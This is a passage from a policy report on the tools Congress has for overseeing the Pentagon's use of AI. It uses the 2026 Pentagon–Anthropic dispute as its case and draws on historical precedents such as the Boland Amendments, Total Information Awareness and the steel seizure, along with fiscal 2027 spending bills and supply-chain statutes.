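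The committee also proved durable, since the Senate made it permanent in 1948 as the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It was unusually good at verification because senators could walk through a factory and take an engine apart. Secrecy was a greater obstacle. In 1943 the committee's staff came upon a huge plant in Washington State, whose undisclosed purpose was to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did.

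Senator Harry Truman was a Democrat investigating a Democratic administration. After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted his committee dissolved, but it survived because the Senate majority kept renewing it. A senator in the minority could have written the same letters to the War Department but could not have compelled anyone to testify.

### The JEDI cloud contract

DOD kept to its plan to buy cloud computing from a single company despite letters, reporting requirements, a funding condition and an inspector general's inquiry. The contract, Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Competitors suspected that DOD had written the terms to suit Amazon.

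In 2018 congressional appropriators told DOD to justify choosing one supplier instead of several for JEDI, its planned cloud computing contract. They also held back money for moving data to JEDI until DOD explained its wider cloud strategy. DOD sent its explanations and kept its plan to use one supplier. That October two House Republicans, Steve Womack and Tom Cole, asked the inspector general to investigate. In the summer of 2019 some Republican senators asked for a delay, while Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee urged the president not to allow one. DOD paused to review the contract, but President Trump had his own quarrel with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and may have wanted a delay even without the senators' request. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

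The inspector general reported in April 2020 that choosing a single supplier had been reasonable. The report reached no conclusion about whether the White House had influenced the award, because DOD's lawyers had told witnesses not to answer questions about their contacts with the White House. The lawyers cited the presidential communications privilege, which the president controls and which limited what a watchdog inside the executive branch could learn.

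Amazon sued, and in February 2020 a judge ordered work on JEDI to stop. DOD told Congress in January 2021 that a long lawsuit over Trump's alleged interference could put the project in doubt. In April the judge refused to dismiss that part of the case, and in July DOD canceled the contract.

DOD's official reason for canceling the contract was that its needs had changed. It later divided the replacement among four companies, which is roughly what critics in Congress had wanted from the start, so their pressure may have shaped it. But DOD had resisted those critics for three years, and it canceled the contract within three months of an unfavorable court ruling. A losing bidder can go to court without a committee chair's consent, and a judge can stop the work.

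### What Congress learned about the Anthropic dispute

The 2026 ultimatum left Congress three days to act. Senators complained immediately, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked why the argument was happening in public. Wicker expected a settlement and said DOD had "other sources" if Anthropic refused. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said, "This is happening because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons.

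On February 26, the Alliance for Secure AI, the libertarian student organization Young Americans for Liberty and the government watchdog Common Cause (2026) asked committee leaders for an inquiry. They wanted Hegseth to testify, the committees to obtain documents from DOD and the four AI companies, and DOD to report regularly on AI in classified systems. A staffer said in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* that the House Armed Services Committee was following the dispute but had not taken a position.

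The most serious attempt to intervene was a private letter to Hegseth and Amodei, which Axios' *Top Senate defense leaders intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic AI dispute* (2026) revealed on the day of the deadline. Wicker and Reed signed it with Mitch McConnell and Chris Coons, the chair and ranking member of the defense appropriations subcommittee. ABC News' *Anthropic says latest Pentagon contract doesn’t bar AI use for autonomous weapons* quotes the text. The senators asked both sides to extend the talks and work with Congress. They noted that DOD said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or to use autonomous weapons without "humans on the loop", meaning people who supervise and can step in. They called these "positions that we in Congress endorse". They also thought that "lawful use" needed more work and perhaps new legislation.

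These four senators had more influence over DOD's budget and policy than almost anyone else in the Senate, and two of them belonged to the president's party. Their letter had no visible effect on the dispute. Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic that afternoon, before the deadline had passed. *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) condemned the designation the same day. Two other Democrats, Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen, had led their own letter urging Hegseth to end his "intimidation campaign" and negotiate (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

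Congress received the notice that the designation statute requires. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that it went to House and Senate leaders and to several committees, including Armed Services, Appropriations and Intelligence. Hegseth wrote that he relied in part on a DOD risk analysis and on advice from senior staff that Anthropic's restrictions created national security risks. The notice gave Congress little basis for judging whether his decision was right.

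Lawmakers had a chance to ask questions on the day the company's letter arrived and the day after. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a House Armed Services hearing. It reports that Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, asked Michael Duffey, the under secretary who oversees buying weapons and equipment, whether DOD had considered narrower steps, such as canceling the contract or issuing new procurement guidance. She said that punishing one vendor for terms like those DOD had accepted from OpenAI was retaliation.

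Duffey said he had been part of the consultations beforehand. He argued that AI services need constant updates from the vendor, which creates vulnerabilities, so DOD needs suppliers it can trust. He said other vendors had since offered their services without Anthropic's limits, and he promised to send further information. The hearing changed no policy, and Jacobs had only a few minutes with a witness, but her question identified the weak point in DOD's case. On the same question, Judge Lin, who had the administrative file, later found no sign that DOD had weighed any alternative.

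Also on March 5, 35 former military officials, executives and advocates sent a letter asking the leaders of the armed services committees to investigate, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories stressed that they came from different parties and perspectives. Republicans in Congress mostly stayed out of the dispute. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, declined to comment until he had a full briefing, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*.

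The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision* includes a transcript of the Arizona Democrat questioning Emil Michael at a later Senate hearing. Kelly asked how DOD could call Claude a sabotage risk and still let troops fighting Iran use it. Michael answered that DOD had frozen the code and blocked all updates, so nothing could change in the middle of a battle. Kelly replied that the frozen version must then have been safe enough to use. Michael then said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons. He also complained that the company had questioned whether the military had misused Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This "gave us the sense that this was not a reliable partner", he said.

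That admission was useful because it put on record that asking questions had counted against a supplier. But Kelly did not raise with Michael that Anthropic had offered months earlier to give up most of the restrictions Michael listed. Soon afterward the chair, Joni Ernst, moved to end the exchange. A committee lawyer with Fulton's time and documents could have pursued both points.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same committee, sought information by letter. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026) announced an "investigation" on March 23, but a single senator in the minority cannot compel anyone to take part. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the terms DOD had offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, the less intrusive measures it had considered, and its use of purchased data on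 Americans. She set a deadline of April 6 and also wrote to Sam Altman. By July 6, DOD had announced its agreements with eight companies, but it had told her only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She wrote to Hegseth again that day and set a new deadline of July 20.

Lawsuits by The Intercept and by Anthropic made contract papers and Michael's memorandum public. Senator Mark Warner, the ranking Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, instead questioned the AI companies. He asked, among other things, whether they had trained or tested models for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Companies have more reason than DOD to keep a senator happy, but secrecy rules limit what they can tell him.

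No committee appears to have subpoenaed DOD or Anthropic over the dispute by early December. Later requests for a watchdog investigation concerned how the military was using AI. In September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that during the Iran war the military had prepared to act on a false claim, produced with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Within days, Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026), they also cited a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data.

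In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump, mainly to ask about his own use of chatbots, and cited both incidents. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they requested a closed-door briefing by November 11 on vendor contracts, security and the preservation of records. They had no subpoena power to compel a response, but the November elections will affect who holds that power from January.

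GAO found that the office DOD chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO also asked ten parts of DOD about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched DOD's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The unfilled positions are stronger evidence of a problem with oversight than these responses, because the sample was small and GAO selected the projects, so the proportions may not hold across DOD.

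### What DOD must report on its own

A statutory reporting requirement does not depend on a sympathetic committee chair, because an earlier Congress has already made it law. It also remains in force after the officials who first had to report leave office. Congress has used the last three NDAAs to build up such requirements around Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2026 NDAA also requires DOD to set up AI bodies, including a steering committee on advanced AI and a team to assess models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe the provisions in *The NDAA*.

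| Law | What DOD must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal 2024 | Brief the defense committees on any change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
| NDAA for fiscal 2025 | Report on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notify the committees in writing of any waiver of the directive | 30 days after the waiver |
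| Section 1535 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 |
| Section 1535 | Send Congress the committee's report | January 31, 2027 |
| Section 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | June 1, 2026 |
| Section 1533 | Finish a standard method of assessment | June 1, 2027 |
| Section 1533 | Assess DOD's major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |

Section 1061, which requires notice when DOD waives the directive's senior review, is the most precise of these. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though DOD can add a classified annex. A committee could therefore discuss the main facts in public, which it usually cannot do after a secret briefing.

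There are ways around the reporting requirement. Basumallik and colleagues point out that DOD need not tell the committees when a waiver runs past its expected end. A waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report. DOD can also rewrite the directive so that a weapon no longer needs a waiver. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. The 2024 law would then give DOD 30 days to brief the committees, but the briefing would come after the new rules took effect. None of the duties in the table covers Anthropic's other red line, the surveillance of Americans.

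The AI Futures Steering Committee must propose policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its report must cover ways to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse. But Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. As of June 30, there was no public sign that DOD had met the April 1 deadline for setting it up, though DOD may have done so quietly, since the law does not require an announcement. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth to have DOD brief congressional staff on the committee within 60 days.

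Section 1533 has better checks, because DOD must brief the defense committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone, starting with the creation of the team. The team must judge performance, security and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress left the standards to DOD and set no minimum that a model has to meet. The first required assessments of major systems are not due until nearly two years after the break with Anthropic, and AI companies will have replaced their models several times by then.

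A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in DOD and is no longer in research or testing. A targeting tool used by a few dozen analysts could determine who is killed in a strike and fall below that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how DOD will assess such systems. None of the deadlines in the table carries an automatic penalty. When DOD is late, the committees can write again, call a witness, or seek to limit its budget, as they have over other overdue reports.

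## Withholding or conditioning money

Congress can help enforce a reporting deadline by withholding money until the report arrives. It can also forbid spending on an activity, which in effect outlaws the activity while the ban lasts. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, so a funding limit can worry the official who signs a contract as well as the secretary who wants it signed.

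### How a funding limit works

Most of these limits begin with the words "None of the funds". The House of Representatives' *HR 9495* (2026), the defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2027, contains dozens of them. One bars nuclear-armed missile interceptors, and another bars charging topless entertainment to a government travel card. If the next words are "made available by this Act", the limit covers only the money in that bill, whereas "made available by this or any other Act" also covers money Congress provided in other laws.

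Some clauses delay spending instead of forbidding it. The House bill would stop the Navy from contracting for the first of Trump's planned battleships until the Navy secretary certifies that its weapons are mature enough. Congress has also used this approach on a smaller scale, by limiting officials' travel money. After DOD held back material on the boat strikes that Wicker and Reed had asked about, the fiscal 2026 NDAA froze a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until DOD handed over unedited video of the strikes. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) identifies two more travel limits in the Senate's next authorization bill. One would last until Hegseth reports on progress in software buying, and the other until the Army certifies that its senior buyers are qualified. A travel limit takes no money from the troops, but it is a small penalty for a secretary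 determined to keep a secret.

A limit in an appropriations act normally expires at the end of the fiscal year, on September 30. GAO and the courts presume this unless Congress uses words of permanence such as "hereafter". Congress can renew a limit every year, as it has done since 2011, under three presidents, with the ban on using funds to move Guantánamo detainees to the United States. The House bill would renew that ban again. But each renewal gives the executive another chance to bargain the limit away. When Congress is late with its appropriations bills, stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding and conditions, which delays any new limit.

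Breaking a funding limit has few consequences in practice. In 2014 DOD sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the appropriations act required. GAO concluded that DOD had broken both that act and the Antideficiency Act, but no one was prosecuted.

### Tankers and satellites

The dispute over the Boeing tanker lease began with section 8159 of the fiscal 2002 defense appropriations act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. Boeing had lost airline orders after the September 11 attacks, and the Air Force wanted to replace its old refueling aircraft. Senate appropriators added the section, which let the Air Force lease up to 100 "general purpose Boeing 767 aircraft", although the armed services committees had not authorized the plan.

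The fiscal 2003 NDAA gave those committees another chance to review the lease. Before signing, the Air Force needed either new funds for the lease or a reprogramming, which means moving money Congress provided for something else. By custom, a request like this needs the consent of all four defense committees. Three agreed in 2003, but the Senate Armed Services Committee did not. That August, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that leasing would cost over a billion dollars more than buying the same aircraft.

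Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, obtained thousands of internal Boeing documents and held a hearing in September. In November Congress cut the lease to 20 aircraft and let the Air Force buy up to 80 more. On November 24, the day Bush signed that law, Boeing fired its chief financial officer and Darleen Druyun, who had negotiated with the company over the tankers as an Air Force official while discussing a job there. DOD suspended the deal about a week later. In October 2004 a judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison, and Congress barred the lease in the fiscal 2005 NDAA.

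The Air Force never leased a single tanker. Druyun's crime was part of the reason, but one committee's refusal had kept the contract unsigned long enough for the evidence to come out. The result lasted, and the Air Force later held a competition, which Boeing won in 2011 with an offer to sell the aircraft. Congress could easily check compliance, because a fleet of tankers could not be hidden and the Air Force could not pay for one without asking the committees.

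About fifteen years earlier, Congress had used a spending ban to stop a weapon test. The Air Force was developing an anti-satellite missile that an F-15 fighter could launch, and on September 13, 1985, it used one to destroy an American research satellite. The Soviet Union had declared a halt to its own anti-satellite tests in 1983, and many members of Congress feared that more American tests would start an arms race in space.

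The fiscal 1986 defense appropriations law, enacted in December 1985, barred money from "this Act or any other Act" for testing the Air Force's anti-satellite weapon "against an object in space". The ban would end only if the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested such a weapon again. The Air Force had launched two target satellites for its next tests days before the law took effect, but it never shot at them.

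The Air Force found a lawful way to continue testing. In 1986 it fired the missile twice at points in space, using the heat of stars as a target for its sensor. These tests were useful for engineering but could not show that the weapon would hit a satellite. Congress renewed the ban, and in 1988 the Air Force dropped the program, whose costs had also grown. The United States did not destroy another satellite until 2008, when the Navy shot down a failing one.

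The ban therefore changed what DOD did within weeks, and its effect outlasted the clause. Compliance was unusually easy to check, because a president could have evaded the ban only by destroying an object where others could detect it. The 1985 test had left more than 250 pieces of debris large enough for radar to track, and the Soviet Union was monitoring space too. Congress had also forbidden one specific act and left DOD free to do research.

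### Nicaragua and Total Information Awareness

Congress passed the Boland Amendments, named for Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, to limit the Reagan administration's secret support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In December 1982 it barred the CIA and DOD from using that year's defense money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration replied that its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and it continued supporting the contras. A year later Congress capped that support at $24 million.

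The October 1984 version was much tighter. It covered the CIA, DOD and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". It barred spending that had the purpose or effect of supporting, "directly or indirectly", anyone's military operations in Nicaragua. Because the ban covered effect as well as purpose, the administration could no longer rely on its earlier argument about purpose.

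The CIA largely withdrew, and the staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign policy, took over. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, helped run a private supply network for the contras. Saudi Arabia contributed $32 million, and wealthy Americans also donated. North's network received about $3.8 million more from secret sales of American missiles to Iran. A lawyer at a White House oversight board advised that the ban did not apply to the council's staff. When House members asked about press reports in 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied that his staff had broken the law.

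Congress learned the truth by accident, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American crew member in October 1986 and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran in November. McFarlane later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. Juries convicted North and John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

The amendments cut the contras off from open American funding and made the remaining operation depend on foreign donors and lies to Congress, which turned its exposure into a scandal. But the support they were meant to stop continued, and the restrictions did not last. Congress changed the rules almost yearly and approved $100 million for the contras in October 1986, the same month the plane went down. Verification failed completely because the committees had to rely on answers from the officials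 who were breaking the rule.

Poindexter returned to government in 2002 to run Total Information Awareness, a research program at DARPA, DOD's advanced research agency. The program aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records, potentially including Americans' travel, purchases and medical histories. It is the closest historical match to the bulk analysis that Anthropic refused to support.

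Press coverage in late 2002 caused an outcry. In February 2003 Congress cut off the program's funds unless DOD explained it in a report within 90 days or the president certified a need for it. Congress also barred using the program on Americans without a new law. DOD sent the report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer Poindexter resigned after another of his projects, a market for betting on events such as terrorist attacks, embarrassed DOD.

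That September, Congress ended the program in section 8131 of the fiscal 2004 defense appropriations act. The drafters expected another change of name, so their ban covered the program under both titles, "any successor program" and its individual components, whichever agency paid for them. But the same section exempted counterterrorism "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex. DOD could use those tools only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

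In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts of the program had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA) under the new names Basketball and Topsail. Congress had written the exception itself, and some of its members knew what the annex contained, although people often describe the move as agencies defying Congress. The public program ended, and DARPA closed Poindexter's office, but only the few members and staff with access to the annex could check whether anyone was using the technology that moved on Americans.

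### What DOD would have to hide

These results depended on whether the forbidden act itself would be visible. Destroying a satellite leaves debris and a lease leaves aircraft and invoices, but a different office can analyze records or pay rebels under a new name. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the results, since the anti-satellite missile was also a military program with many secrets.

Anthropic's two red lines differ in how easily Congress could enforce them through spending. A fully autonomous weapon is a physical product that somebody must build, test and buy, so Congress could refuse money for fielding a particular type, and auditors could count the weapons. A ban would be harder to enforce on a drone that can attack with or without a person's approval. The choice may be a software setting, and auditors could not tell from a budget table or a photograph of the drone which setting a unit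 used in combat. A funding ban would work best against weapons that have no means for a person to approve a strike.

Mass surveillance with AI is much closer to Total Information Awareness. An agency could buy location data through one account, pay for a general-purpose model through another, and combine them on a classified network. Neither purchase would reveal that combination.

AI models are also cheap. Anthropic's agreement, worth at most $100 million a year, would come to about 0.01% of the roughly $1.07 trillion in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. Boeing's tankers cost so much that the Air Force had to ask Congress for the money, but DOD could pay for a model from an ordinary operating account. DOD can also get a model inside a contractor's software, as it did with Claude, and the purchase may then be listed as a data platform or a cloud service.

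The four agreements of July 2025 were "other transactions", a flexible kind of deal that is exempt from most procurement rules. Field reports that the fiscal 2027 authorization proposals include a requirement to disclose other transactions publicly in the same way as contracts. Disclosure would help committees find the agreements but would not show them what users ask the models to do.

Reprogramming rules would do little to restrict military use of AI. The House bill bars DOD from using reprogrammed money to start "a new program, project, or activity" unless the need is urgent and the committees have received written notice. Adding a model to an existing intelligence system does not necessarily count as a new program. A ban that named a model or vendor would also soon be out of date, given how quickly DOD replaced Claude.

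A useful AI clause would have to describe the conduct it prohibits. It could bar DOD from using any AI system, however funded, to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data without a court order. That wording would also apply to later models and contractors. The 1984 Boland Amendment shows how to cover an activity's effects as well as its stated purpose, and the 2003 ban shows how to cover successor programs. Neither clause gave anyone outside the executive a way to see what was happening, so an AI clause would also need to require agencies to keep records of how they use the models and let inspectors read them freely.

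Appropriators could fund DOD's understaffed office for responsible AI and its steering committee on advanced AI, and withhold some of the money for autonomous systems until DOD hires the staff. This condition is easier to enforce than a ban on a kind of analysis because committees can count filled positions.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved HR 9495 by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). These are its main clauses on AI, autonomy, computing and surveillance:

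| Section | Subject | What the clause would do |
|---|---|---|
| 8075 | Intelligence about Americans | Bar money for integrating foreign intelligence unless agencies collected and processed it lawfully, and require them to handle Americans' information under Fourth Amendment protections "as implemented through Executive Order No. 12333" |
| 8087 | NSA surveillance | Bar the NSA from using the money to target Americans under section 702 of FISA, or to acquire, monitor or store the contents of their electronic communications from public providers under section 501 |
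| 8097 | Software | Require modular software with an interface layer that the government owns, separate from the vendor's own code |
| 8141 | Autonomous warfare | Let the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and a counter-drone task force spend research money on buying and operating equipment, starting 15 days after DOD sends Congress a detailed plan |
| 8144 | Savings from AI | Cut the bill's total by $1 billion to reflect savings from "business process modernization and the deployment of artificial intelligence", without touching civil servants' pay |
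| 8151 | Computing | Provide $5.25 billion for computing equipment on DOD's own premises, starting 30 days after DOD sends a plan, and bar chips from certain Chinese makers even where DOD has a waiver |

Neither these clauses nor anything else in sections 8011 to 8161, which make up most of the bill's general provisions, would limit what DOD may do with an AI model. The surveillance clauses leave open the gap that worried Amodei. Section 8087 covers only one agency and two legal authorities, and under the second authority it covers only the contents of communications. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, could still buy location records from a broker. Section 8075 covers more agencies, but its standard is an executive order that a president can rewrite.

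Section 8141 exempts autonomous warfare from a general rule in the same bill that stops DOD from using research money to buy equipment for operational use. In return, DOD must explain how it will spend the money, but it does not have to explain how the weapons will choose targets or who will approve a strike.

Section 8097 could also weaken the companies' bargaining position. If the government owns the layer that connects a model to the rest of a system, it can replace a vendor more easily. This sensibly protects DOD from depending on one vendor, but a vendor that refuses to allow a use would then cause DOD even less trouble than Anthropic did.

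House Democrats objected that the $1 billion cut would let Hegseth choose what to cut without consulting Congress. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *fy27 defense bill summary* calls the expected AI savings a "false assumption". That complaint concerns the budget and Congress's control over it, not the use of AI in war. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports another addition, which requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases.

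House appropriators have written limits on conduct into spending bills before. In June 2025, after Hegseth had shared strike plans over the Signal messaging app, Republicans on the committee added language against insecure communications among senior officials and restricted military action on American soil (Shane, 2025, *House appropriators OK rebukes to recent DOD scandals in budget bill*). The fiscal 2027 bill blocks a 2022 memorandum on reproductive health care, any successor to it, and "any substantially similar rule or policy", so that renaming the policy would not evade the ban. The committee faces no technical obstacle to writing an AI clause the same way.

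The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The bill is a draft that the committee may still amend. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans, treats autonomy as something to buy more of. It lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, and its passage on drones mentions no limits on their use. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules on human judgment that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 are in the authorization bill. Those rules largely follow language from Reed and from Coons, who is also a defense appropriator.

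The Senate text may matter more for where it puts the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that DOD asked for part of its fiscal 2027 funding for drones and AI as mandatory spending, outside the yearly appropriations bills. Congress would provide it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a bill without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A clause limiting funds in "this Act" would not apply to that money, and DOD would not have to ask Congress for it again the next year.

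The Republican-led committee disliked this arrangement, mainly because one-time money is a poor basis for weapons production. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, quotes the committee's warning that relying on reconciliation "threatens" Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense program. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that DOD had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after the law passed.

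The committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the annual budget, including funds for autonomous systems. If that change survives negotiations with the House, DOD will have to request the money again each year, and Congress will be able to attach conditions each time.

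## Laws that let the executive compel or exclude a supplier

When a seller refuses an ordinary buyer's terms, the buyer can only shop elsewhere. In February 2026 Hegseth could also threaten to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits, or to shut the company out of other firms' military work. Congress had given the executive both kinds of power by statute, so it can also narrow them. Small differences in statutory wording can matter a great deal. That year, two courts reviewed DOD's decision under two similar statutes and reached opposite results.

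### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers union announced a strike. President Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union postponed the strike while the board worked. The steel companies would not accept the board's proposals unless they could raise prices by more than the government wanted. On April 8, 1952, hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf.

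Congress had provided other ways to handle the problem. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let the president ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. While writing that law, Congress considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in an emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 did let the government take property, but Truman's lawyers thought its procedure too slow. Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief. He reported the seizure the next day to Congress, which neither approved nor stopped it.

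The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Truman gave the mills back, and the union went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which bases its scale of presidential power on three categories:

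1. Congress has authorized the act. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where inaction by Congress may invite the president to act.
3. The act conflicts with the will of Congress, expressed or implied. The president then has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever power Congress has over the same subject.

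Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed several laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. But he doubted that judges could do much for a passive legislature, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." In 1953 Congress took back the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property by letting it expire.

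### Four laws and their conditions

A president who acts within a statute is in Jackson's first category, so the conditions in the statute matter more than anything the president claims for himself. These are the main conditions in the laws that bear on the 2026 disputes:

| Law | Trigger | Required findings | Notice to Congress | Reach over other firms | Review by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
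| Defense Production Act, Title I (1950) | A contract the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense | The firm is capable of performing the contract | None for a single order | The firm's suppliers must also give the order priority | Ordinary lawsuits, with few limits in the text for a judge to apply |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Reasons, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | Subcontractors and components on national security systems | Lawsuits in district court, though the secretary can shut out bid protests by restricting disclosure |
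| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate technology the government buys | The same two findings, after a joint recommendation from senior procurement and technology officials | Notice of the decision to committees and leaders | Subcontractors on the contracts covered | A petition directly to the D.C. Circuit |
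| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A risk to national security or foreign policy from an item reaching foreigners | Usually no formal finding for an order to one company | Yearly report | Anyone who handles the item, in any country | Exempt from the usual suits against agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible |

### Forcing a company to supply

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a firm to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of other work. DOD places hundreds of thousands of these priority orders a year, most of them routine. Willfully refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Presidents have also used the act for purposes other than weapons, as when Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 Biden used a different part of it to make developers of the most powerful AI models report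 their safety tests, a requirement that Trump ended in January 2025.

A priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act normally changes the sequence in which a company fills its orders. Hegseth threatened to use the act to change Anthropic's terms, but it is doubtful that Title I allows this. Commerce Department regulations let a firm reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale, or if the firm does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits on military use were established terms, since its military policy had contained them from the start.

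DOD could have replied that it wanted the same software with only a contract clause changed. Title I also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, a phrase that government lawyers would surely have cited. The government's case would have been weaker if DOD had also needed Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests, because the retrained model would arguably be a product the company did not sell.

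Hegseth never issued an order, so no court has settled the question. The threat had few consequences for him. Even if he had carried it out, the act would not have required him to notify Congress of that specific order or explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

### A ban that no statute supported

Hegseth's post barring military contractors from any commercial business with Anthropic went further than any procurement law. On its face, it would have required a company that sold boots to the Army to stop using Claude to answer emails from its retail customers.

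The 2010 statute is much narrower. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, including as a subcontractor, and DOD's regulations don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Congress imposed a broader ban in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, even if they use it only in business unrelated to the government. The law firm Venable pointed out in a note to clients, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, that the Huawei ban had explicit statutory authority and that Hegseth's had no clear equivalent.

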